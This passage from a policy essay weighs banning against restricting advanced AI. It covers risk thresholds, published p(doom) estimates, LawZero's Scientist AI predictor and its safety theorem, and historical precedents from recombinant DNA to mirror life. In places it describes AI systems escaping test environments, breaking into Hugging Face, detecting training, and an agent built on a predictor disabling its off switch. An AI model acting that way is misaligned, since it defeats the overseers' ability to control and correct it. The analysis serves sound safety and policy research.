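| Jones, risk aversion near 1 | 35 per cent | 1.9 | 18 per cent |
| Jones, risk aversion 2, half the risk of death | 29 per cent | 2.4 | 14 per cent |
| Growiec and Prettner, year of life worth six years of consumption | 16 per cent | 5.3 | 7 per cent |
| Jones, risk aversion 2, no medical gain | 4.9 per cent | 19 | 2 per cent |
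| Growiec and Prettner, main case | 0.28 per cent | 356 | 0.11 per cent |

Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the risk worth accepting. Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, a planner who discounts the future less accepts less risk, since more is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, the same planner may accept a risk above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. The second result assumes humanity can never get those longer lives any other way. If ordinary research or restricted AI would achieve them a century later, the risky system would bring them forward by only a hundred years, a small part of a very long future.

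### Published estimates of the danger

These limits are useful only alongside an estimate of the danger. Growiec and Prettner collect public estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar, often called p(doom). Yann LeCun's is below 0.01 per cent, and a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions, estimated 0.38 per cent. Dario Amodei has said 10 to 25 per cent, Yoshua Bengio 20, Geoffrey Hinton 50 and Eliezer Yudkowsky more than 95. In March 2026, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 of those percentage points coming from AI.

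The estimates measure different things. Only some cover a fixed period, and many combine the chance that somebody builds the dangerous system with the chance that it then causes a disaster. Growiec and Prettner separate four events: transformative AI arrives, it takes over decisions from people, and its goals either are wrong from the start or go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If each event has a 50 per cent chance given what came before, the total chance of doom is about 19 per cent, or 37.5 per cent given that somebody builds the AI. A government deciding whether to allow the system needs the second figure, since the first is low partly because the system may never exist.

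The estimates hardly matter to somebody whose limit is as low as 0.28 per cent or as high as 97, because nearly all of them, including the superforecasters', are above the first figure and hardly any are above the second. They matter a great deal to somebody with a limit of around 16 per cent, who would continue if they accepted the Metaculus forecast and stop if they accepted Hinton's. Evidence that a class of systems must escape would settle the question of unrestricted systems for almost all such people. They would then need estimates of how often restricted systems fail and how often people break bans, which p(doom) surveys don't cover.

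### When nobody knows the probability

Estimates range from 0.01 to 95 per cent, which suggests that nobody really knows. The precautionary principle, common in environmental law, holds that where serious and irreversible harm is possible, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a duty to regulate does not determine whether states should ban a class of systems or restrict it.

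The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more basic objection. A strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option might cause serious harm. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market to avoid side effects may let patients die when the drug would have saved them. Banning advanced AI might likewise lead to millions of deaths that the AI would have prevented, and those deaths would be irreversible. The principle supports a ban only if people apply it to the risks of the AI and not to the risks of the ban.

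Sunstein proposed a narrower rule, the anti-catastrophe principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under this rule, when people cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes and some are catastrophic, they should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein adds that the danger must be more than fanciful, and that people should consider what the precautions cost, since an expensive precaution can cause a disaster of its own. The rule avoids the paralysis of the stronger principle because it compares worst outcomes. Delayed cures would be a terrible loss, but less bad than extinction because humanity would survive.

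This rule clearly counts against unrestricted systems if the alternative is a ban that nobody breaks. With a realistic ban, it gives no clear answer. Somebody may build the system in secret, so the worst outcome is $-L$ under all three policies. Breaking the tie by choosing the policy with the greatest benefit would mean choosing unrestricted systems, which is absurd. The worst outcomes are equally bad but not equally likely, so choosing a policy requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

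A government can often choose between restriction and a ban from a range of estimates, without knowing the exact risk. Suppose experts agree only that restriction would add between 0.1 and 2 percentage points to the risk under a ban. With $B$ at 1, $r$ at 0.4 and $L$ at 100, restriction could turn out better than the ban by 0.3 or worse by 1.6. A cautious government would choose the ban, because the most it could lose by choosing wrongly would then be 0.3 rather than 1.6. If the experts could narrow the range to between 0.1 and 0.3 points, restriction would be better across the whole range.

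### Keeping reversible options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when only one of two choices is irreversible, people who ignore what they might learn later undervalue waiting. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. The freedom to use later information therefore has value, which economists call option value. Jones cites a similar result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are partly irreversible.

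Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a class of systems is uncontrollable, in which case building it is certain to end in disaster, and that otherwise it is perfectly safe. With $B$ at 1 and $L$ at 100, building immediately has an expected value of

$$0.995 \times 1 - 0.005 \times 100 = 0.495.$$

Building the systems immediately is better than never building them, which is worth 0. But if the government waits until researchers discover whether the systems can be controlled, and the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, the expected value rises to $0.995 \times 0.9$, or about 0.90. That is almost twice the value of building immediately. Even if the research missed one uncontrollable class in five, waiting would be worth about 0.80.

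The argument for waiting fails if researchers never learn anything, because waiting then only loses benefits. The government would do better to build the system immediately or, if the risk is higher, give it up. There is a serious possibility that ten more years of testing would leave people about as uncertain as they are now, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence once systems can recognise the tests. The option value of waiting is highest for research that could settle the question without relying on such tests, such as work on methods for reading a system's goals from its internal workings.

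Bostrom's answer to this problem is to study the finished system before deploying it. The timing model includes the danger only from launch onward, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. If a class of systems is uncontrollable, disaster could happen while researchers pause to study it.

Restricted systems can reduce the loss from waiting. In the example, they would recover 0.04 of the 0.1 lost to the delay, so they would be worth using if they added less than 0.04 percentage points of risk during the wait. They might also help with the research. For instance, using predictors to check agents could teach people something about control that they wouldn't learn under a ban on the whole technology.

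However, a restriction is only partly reversible, because a government that tightens the rules later can't make people forget a training method discovered while building a permitted system. A ban avoids spreading that knowledge and is easy to lift in law, but lifting it would come too late for patients who had died in the meantime, and Bostrom may be right that a temporary ban could become permanent by habit. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument therefore favours restriction only where the permitted work teaches people more about controlling the dangerous systems than about building them.

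## Whether restricted systems stay safe and stay restricted

A restriction works only if the permitted systems don't cause a disaster themselves and people don't turn them into the forbidden kind. Both risks are easier to judge for a particular design than for restricted systems in general. The most developed design is the Scientist AI, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025 and LawZero is now trying to build.

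LawZero's overview *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the opportunities a system has to act). The design keeps the intelligence and limits the other two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, made the mathematical case for this design in July 2026 by analysing its central component, a predictor. The predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true.

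### "Someone claimed X" and "X"

Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, including its lies, sales pitches and pleas for survival. The Scientist AI's designers want to prevent this imitation by changing the training data. Before training, software would sort every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems would count as facts. Nearly everything else would be labeled as something a particular source said at a particular time. If a Flat Earth website said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward, the predictor would learn only that the website said so that year.

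Claims then serve as evidence about the world. Suppose a drug has a 50 per cent chance of working. Its manufacturer has a 95 per cent chance of claiming that it works if it does, and a 90 per cent chance if it doesn't, so the claim raises the probability that the drug works to only 51 per cent. If an independent laboratory had a 90 per cent chance of reporting success for a working drug and a 10 per cent chance for a useless one, its report of success would raise the probability to 90 per cent.

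Whenever a source claims X, training also requires the predictor to estimate whether X is true. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning of "X is true", because one fact can explain many claims by different people, along with any measurements. This is plausible for drugs but less obvious for history or politics, where there are few measurements and "most experts would agree with X" might explain the claims about as well. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the answers stay the same when somebody rephrases or translates the question. They also give requirements for the sorting software but no finished method.

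### Why training ignores the effects of answers

A predictor that can influence events can be accurate simply by making its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays for Brazil and loses on purpose.

The same can happen without sabotage. Suppose a bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing if the predictor announces 20 per cent, but a 99 per cent chance if it announces 99 per cent, because depositors would panic. Either forecast would be accurate, but the average squared error would be 0.16 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. Training that scored forecasts against later events would therefore favour the forecast that causes the panic.

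The Scientist AI's training would score the predictor's probabilities only against a fixed dataset collected beforehand, never by what happened after an answer was released. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of training "consequence-invariant". It would rule out the common business practice of releasing three versions and keeping the one that did best with customers, because that would select a predictor for its effects. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, as with the bank, a separate program called the scaffold would choose between them by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the least harmful one.

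A simple example from the paper shows what the formal version of this property covers. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up is whatever the predictor announces, between 25 and 75 per cent, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore drive the number to 10 and keep it nearby by announcing 75 per cent whenever the number is lower and 25 per cent whenever it is higher. Consequence-invariance rules this out because up and down are mirror images, so any pull toward 10 would have to come with an equal pull toward −10. But it permits a pull toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the symmetries of the situation, and real situations are seldom this symmetrical.

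### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the risk too much, the scaffold withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that giving the user this estimate would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

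This assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which it may not be for a doctor in an emergency. Small risks can also add up. If each answer could raise the odds of a disaster by a tenth of a per cent, the increases could compound over 10,000 answers, taking the odds from one in a million to about one in 46. Bengio and colleagues therefore also have to assume that even an ideal predictor behind this guardrail would keep the total added risk within the limit its designers set.

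### What the theorem proves

The safety theorem concerns "dangerous" predictors, meaning those that would raise the odds of the specified harm above that limit even with the guardrail in place. For the harms Bengio and colleagues have in mind, such a predictor would have to underestimate the danger many times, in a coordinated way. The theorem states that

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

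Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training starts. Training loss measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss.

If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous at any given level of loss, and training can increase that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 1,000. If training can increase the share a millionfold, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

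The comparison has to be between predictors with the same loss, because good predictors are also extremely rare among random ones, and training produces them anyway. At each level of loss, the share of predictors that are dangerous is at most $R$ before training, and training multiplies it by at most $C$. The overall chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of the shares after training, so it is at most $C \times R$.

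So the theorem is correct, but it doesn't prove that $C$ and $R$ are small, and nearly everything depends on that. To suggest how small $R$ might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the predictor might have to make 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000.

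They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors are often far from independent. A predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one predictor in 1,000 did this, $R$ would be at least one in 1,000. Training would reduce the problem if the data showed that flattery does harm, because the mistake would then increase the loss.

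The argument that $C$ is small is stronger. An agent rewarded for results gets a direct signal whenever deception works, so training can optimise for deception. The Scientist AI's training contains no such signal, and would increase the share of dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something else that training favours. This is an advantage over current methods, but nobody knows how to calculate either $C$ or $R$. Drawing random networks would not give a usable estimate of $R$, because hardly any of them would predict well enough to be relevant. Bengio and colleagues suggest that testers search for dangerous predictors at a given level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but the claim could still be false if testers found none.

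They also exclude several dangers from the theorem:

- people who misuse an honest predictor, or attack it with manipulated questions or data
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- hazards that the training data don't reveal
- several predictors that interact
- agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor

The exclusions are reasonable for a theorem about one component. But a policy that permits predictors also has to deal with misuse and with agents built on them, and the theorem doesn't help with either.

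### No working prototype yet

None of the papers on LawZero's research page reports results from a working Scientist AI. In one LawZero experiment, researchers disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters in different ways during one sentence, and the models could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This is some reason to prefer a design whose safety doesn't depend on the model not knowing this.

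LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, it announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components (LawZero, 2026). In September, it announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). This is a large sum for a nonprofit, but Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April, estimates that a version able to match the leading models would cost billions. The researchers who proved the theorem also don't want to start from an existing language model, except for experiments, because it would already have learned to imitate people.

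The case for the Scientist AI's safety rests on argument, because nobody has yet been able to observe whether one misbehaves, whereas the evidence against today's agents includes real incidents.

### Answers can steer people

Even a system that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. The discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* gives an example in which somebody asks for a cure and the system replies that the patient will soon die in terrible pain. The patient panics and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease and makes the prediction correct.

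The reply in the same discussion is that a tool can find an answer and decide how to present it in separate steps, so that nothing optimises the presentation to make the answer come true. The Scientist AI goes further because its training doesn't reward the effects of the answer or of its presentation. If that training works as intended, it won't push the predictor towards frightening the patient. The predictor might still do so by accident, and the guardrail is meant to catch such cases.

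But people can also lose control to an honest system. Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. Navigation apps only give directions, yet they change traffic across whole cities because drivers follow them. Whoever writes the scaffold's rule for choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts would have a similar influence over everyone who relied on the forecasts. This is a serious problem, but it is closer to passive loss of control, or to misuse by the operator, than to a system resisting its overseers.

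### Goals in a system trained only to predict

Gwern thought the idea that a tool might develop an agent's drives was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at playing the part of agents. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

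These examples are evidence against the methods used to train those systems. GPT-3 learned to imitate people and OpenAI trained o1 to get results, but the Scientist AI would be trained to do neither. A more general worry is that a very good predictor might use its planning ability on its own behalf. It would have a lot of that ability, because predicting a chess grandmaster's moves requires planning about as well as the grandmaster.

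A restricted system's answers might not reveal what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Developers can't see a system's beliefs, so they reward true answers and hope this produces an honest system. According to the paper, such a system may still be dishonest in situations unlike its training. For instance, a system that had learned to give whatever answer its trainers would accept as true would do as well in training as an honest one. The two would differ only on questions where the trainers were wrong, which are the questions people most need help with.

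The Scientist AI design offers a partial answer. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on a question, like the steps in a proof sketch. The predictor assigns each a probability, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. A false answer would therefore need a chain of supporting falsehoods, each consistent with the predictor's other outputs. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* concludes that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The paper presenting the theorem more cautiously concedes that a network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and falls back on the claim that coordinated deception is rare and costly, which amounts to claiming that $C$ and $R$ are small.

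### A predictor in a loop

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent. Suppose somebody wants to keep a factory supplied with steel for ten years. They write a program that lists 20 possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal, carries out the best one and repeats. The combined system plans over a long horizon and acts directly, even though nobody has retrained the predictor.

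An agent built from a predictor and a program that calls it could have the same reason to escape control as the planners that Cohen and colleagues would forbid. The predictor might correctly estimate a 90 per cent chance of success if people can still switch the program off, and 93 per cent if they can't. The program would then disable the switch to raise its chance of success. This would happen even though the predictor has no goal of its own, because the program has one.

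Bengio accepts that people can build agents this way, and plans to do so. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, he says the next step after the guardrail is an agent built from such questions, with a safety goal as well as the user's. He says the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for this agent too. Unlike with today's agents, people could read its goal in the code, and an honest predictor would check each action for harm. Bengio and colleagues give escape from human oversight as an example of a harm the guardrail could check for, which would cover the disabled switch.

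But whoever runs the program can remove the guardrail. Bengio acknowledges that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could do this, or tell the system to "fend for yourself", and that this would be just as dangerous. He therefore wants international agreements as well as safe designs. So the predictor may well be safe, but permitting it does not stop people from building unsafe systems.

Banning agents could also make them more capable when they do arrive. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that tools which are good at planning don't threaten anyone directly but would give agents a head start. Suppose a law forbids agents for ten years while predictors keep improving. The first person to break it could build an agent on predictors that had improved for ten years, and nobody would have practised controlling weaker ones. The post considers speeding up research on agents so that they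 arrive before the tools get too good. That makes little sense if the agents are certain to escape, but the risk of agents being so capable from the start is a good reason to limit how capable the permitted predictors become.

Developers could make conversion harder by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting how many questions each customer may ask. A program that considers 20 actions at each of 500 steps needs 10,000 answers. The limit would also hamper a chemist who wanted to screen 10,000 compounds, and it would not help if somebody stole the model.

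### Why tools tend to become agents

People also have good reasons to turn tools into agents. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan should consider every resource its owner has. One of the most useful is the tool itself, so the best plan might often be to let the tool act.

Gwern makes this case at length, beginning with the economic argument that users want a task done for them rather than explained to them. Having a person approve each step also slows the work by a larger factor as AI gets faster. If an AI system takes one minute for each step and a person takes nine to approve it, removing the person makes the work ten times faster. If the system improves and needs only six seconds, removing the person makes the work 91 times faster. People also get worse at checking as they practice less. In chess, human players at first improved on the computer's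 choices, but later lost games through their own mistakes.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also do better by choosing what to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

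This argument uses "agent" very broadly. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to think about a question. A predictor can make those choices without any goal in the outside world, as the Scientist AI's Explainer would. AlphaGo's games against itself didn't affect the world either. So a ban on long-term planners would leave most of these advantages in place, but it would remove those of running experiments and learning from the results over months, which matter a great deal in science and business.

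### From chat models to agents, 2023 to 2026

The economic argument has held up very well. In March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release by OpenAI, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which called the model in a loop and let it use the web, but it mostly got stuck. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, use software and finish tasks, and by 2025 they were selling agents that could do useful programming.

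METR's estimates show how quickly AI models have improved at software tasks. GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person a few minutes. By November 2026, leading models had reached the same success rate on tasks that take a person a working week, roughly eight times the length they could handle a year earlier. If the latest trend continues, that length will grow tenfold in the next year.

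The intelligence argument has held up fairly well too. The models that answer hard questions best are now largely the same ones that companies sell as agents, and reinforcement learning made them better at both. But those models still get most of their knowledge from predicting text, and nobody has spent comparable sums on building a pure predictor, so this history doesn't show that one must be much less intelligent. Bengio thinks the Scientist AI might even be more capable than current models. Wiblin doubts this, because companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing models, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

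These years also show that converting a predictor into an agent can quickly become easier. Calling a model in a loop was easy in 2023 but produced a poor agent. Building a good one took about two more years and a lot of training. Somebody converting a predictor today would start with much better models and published methods for turning them into agents. A government that relied on conversion being difficult in 2023 would have been right about Auto-GPT, but better agents would soon have proved it wrong.

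All of this happened when there were almost no laws against agents. Gwern accepts that regulation could slow or stop their adoption, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. A restriction would have to withstand that pressure for as long as agents remained uncontrollable.

### What a restriction needs

For a restriction to hold, it has to remove whatever makes the systems dangerous, and converting a restricted system into an unrestricted one has to be hard enough that few people can manage it. Inspectors also need a way to check compliance, and the permitted systems have to be useful enough that most people would rather use them than break the law. The table applies these tests to the main kinds of restricted system.

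| Restricted system | Removes the cause of danger? | Is conversion costly? | Can inspectors check it? | Would people choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agent with its tools switched off | No | No, it takes minutes | Only by constant monitoring | Not for long tasks |
| Agent with a short planning horizon | Yes, while evasion takes longer than the horizon | Moderately, it needs retraining | Partly, from its design | For short tasks |
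| Narrow system such as AlphaFold | Mostly | Yes, it lacks general knowledge | Fairly easily | Yes, in its own field |
| Scientist AI predictor | Yes, if the assumptions hold | No, a short program is enough | From training records, but hardly from its answers | Unknown |

Only narrow systems do well on all four tests, but they also give up the most benefits. The general predictor would keep far more of the benefits, but it does poorly on the conversion test, which matters most if every capable long-term planner would escape. A better safety theorem wouldn't fix this weakness, because the danger comes from what people add to the predictor afterwards.

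The predictor's usefulness under a restriction is also less certain than its supporters suggest. LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for other companies' agents, including Claude and Gemini. It could sell well while agents are legal, since it would let companies keep using them. A law against capable agents would remove most of that market. The predictor's value would then depend on answering questions for scientists, doctors and governments, who would know that a few lines of code would turn it into an agent that could do more for them.

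## When other technologies were banned outright and when they were restricted

Biologists have twice had to decide whether to allow a restricted version of a dangerous technology, knowing that somebody might remove the restriction. In 1975 they accepted weakened bacteria as a safeguard in genetic engineering. In 2024 a group of them rejected a similar safeguard for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Comparing these decisions with how people have handled biological weapons, CFCs and self-replicating nanomachines suggests when people have preferred a ban to a restriction, and why.

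### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut. Nobody knew whether a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread among people and cause cancer.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine other biologists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that postponement might mean some worthwhile experiments never happened. Other work could continue,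 though they urged care with animal DNA.

The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues report in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the participants agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, researchers only had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. The most dangerous ones required air locks, showers on leaving and filtered exhaust air. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. The participants thought such strains could make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude", but wanted researchers to test them rigorously before relying on them.

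Some experiments remained off limits, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. The participants called all their risk ratings provisional and expected to revise them "upward or downward" as evidence came in.

The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976, modelled on Asilomar's containment rules, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. In 1979, government scientists reported giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s, the rules had been relaxed, and most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

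The rules worked well, but largely because the danger was smaller than people had feared. Nobody learned whether they would have contained a bacterium that spread cancer. The case is better evidence for provisional rules, since researchers could find out how dangerous the work was and relax the rules accordingly. AI researchers may find this harder, because an AI system, unlike a bacterium, might behave better when someone is testing it.

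### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The weapons were known to be lethal, and American trials at sea in the 1960s had shown that aircraft could spread microbes over very large areas. But the weapons were unreliable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Officials also worried that further research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

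The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or keep microbes or toxins in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A government laboratory can grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This exception preserved medical research and defences against attack, but it made violations hard to recognise because much of the work looks the same whatever its purpose. The convention also provided no inspectors.

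The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also did medical research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of Biopreparat's directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

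The convention did some good. The United States destroyed its stocks, and no government now claims a right to such weapons. But it also shows how much a ban can depend on trust when it separates forbidden work from permitted work by purpose. Banning all research on dangerous microbes would have made violations easier to recognise, but it would also have meant giving up the vaccines that such research produces.

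### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light:

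$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \to \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2, \qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \to \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2.$$

The chlorine atom comes out of these reactions unchanged, so it can start again. A single atom can destroy around 100,000 molecules of ozone.

The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants or to pumps. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss, although strong confirmation came within months.

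Some substitutes for CFCs still had to be developed. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when it seemed likely. As substitutes became available, governments moved from reducing CFC production to phasing it out. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and poorer ones, with financial help, by 2010. Asthma inhalers remained exempt until manufacturers had developed versions without CFCs.

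Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. They also discovered a serious violation when air samples showed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell after governments investigated. Many of the substitutes warm the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those back too.

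### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler, who later proposed the idea of AI services, imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. Drexler warned that such machines might escape and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

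Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made this the basis of a much broader argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large factories, but Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots would eventually require little more than knowledge, so a small group could use them to do enormous harm. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so the harm from one mistake could keep growing. Joy therefore called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

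Joy's main precedent was Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. It shows that a country can give up a weapon voluntarily, but it gives Joy's argument little support because the Soviet Union kept the weapons and the knowledge survived in every laboratory that worked on vaccines.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed about the dangers but not about the remedy. Kurzweil argued, most fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that thousands of small improvements in chemistry, medicine and electronics, each useful in itself, lead to nanotechnology, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. He thought stopping them all would require a totalitarian government, leave sick people without treatments, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it.

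Kurzweil would give up only particular lines of work, above all machines that can replicate in the natural environment. A permitted machine might need instructions from a central computer to copy itself, so people could stop the copying by cutting the signal. Kurzweil also wanted heavy investment in defences, which he compared to the antivirus software that lets people keep using the internet. The comparison is weak for anything as destructive as grey goo, because antivirus companies usually learn about a new virus after it has infected somebody.

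Joy and Kurzweil agreed that nobody should release self-replicating machines into the wild, but they disagreed about whether people could forbid those machines alone. Joy expected the knowledge gained from permitted work to make the forbidden machines easy to build, while Kurzweil expected most of the field to be separable from them.

In 2004, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, strengthened Kurzweil's argument. It described a desktop factory in which tiny machines, fixed in place, would join molecules into small parts and the small parts into larger ones. Such a factory could make a second factory, so production could still double repeatedly, but each factory would need a supply of special chemicals, power and instructions. It could not move around, live off natural materials or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments could and should prohibit dangerous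 self-replicating machines, since manufacturers would have no use for them.

They granted that somebody could still use advanced nanotechnology to build such a machine, but only "with great difficulty and little incentive". They were more worried about the weapons that an ordinary nanofactory could produce. Nobody has built a nanofactory or a self-replicating nanomachine, so the design is untested. Still, Drexler published a detailed case that manufacturing didn't need self-replicating machines eighteen years after he popularised them, which suggests that a dangerous feature may look essential only because nobody has yet tried hard to do without it.

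### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Evolution can't produce one, because nearly all of an organism's molecules would have to flip at once. A laboratory might be able to. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation granted $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

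In December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to create mirror bacteria, which some of them had long hoped to do. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise microbes partly by the handedness of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares proteins for immune recognition, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve either, since ordinary *E. coli* grows well on nutrients that have no handedness. In the worst case, they would become an invasive species that nobody could remove and that caused lethal infections in many plants and animals, including people.

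All this evidence is indirect, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects one to be at a "gross competitive disadvantage", according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but Ireland reports that it is less certain that the bacteria could evade the immune system. Immune systems also recognise sugars on the surface of cells, and these vary more in handedness than proteins do.

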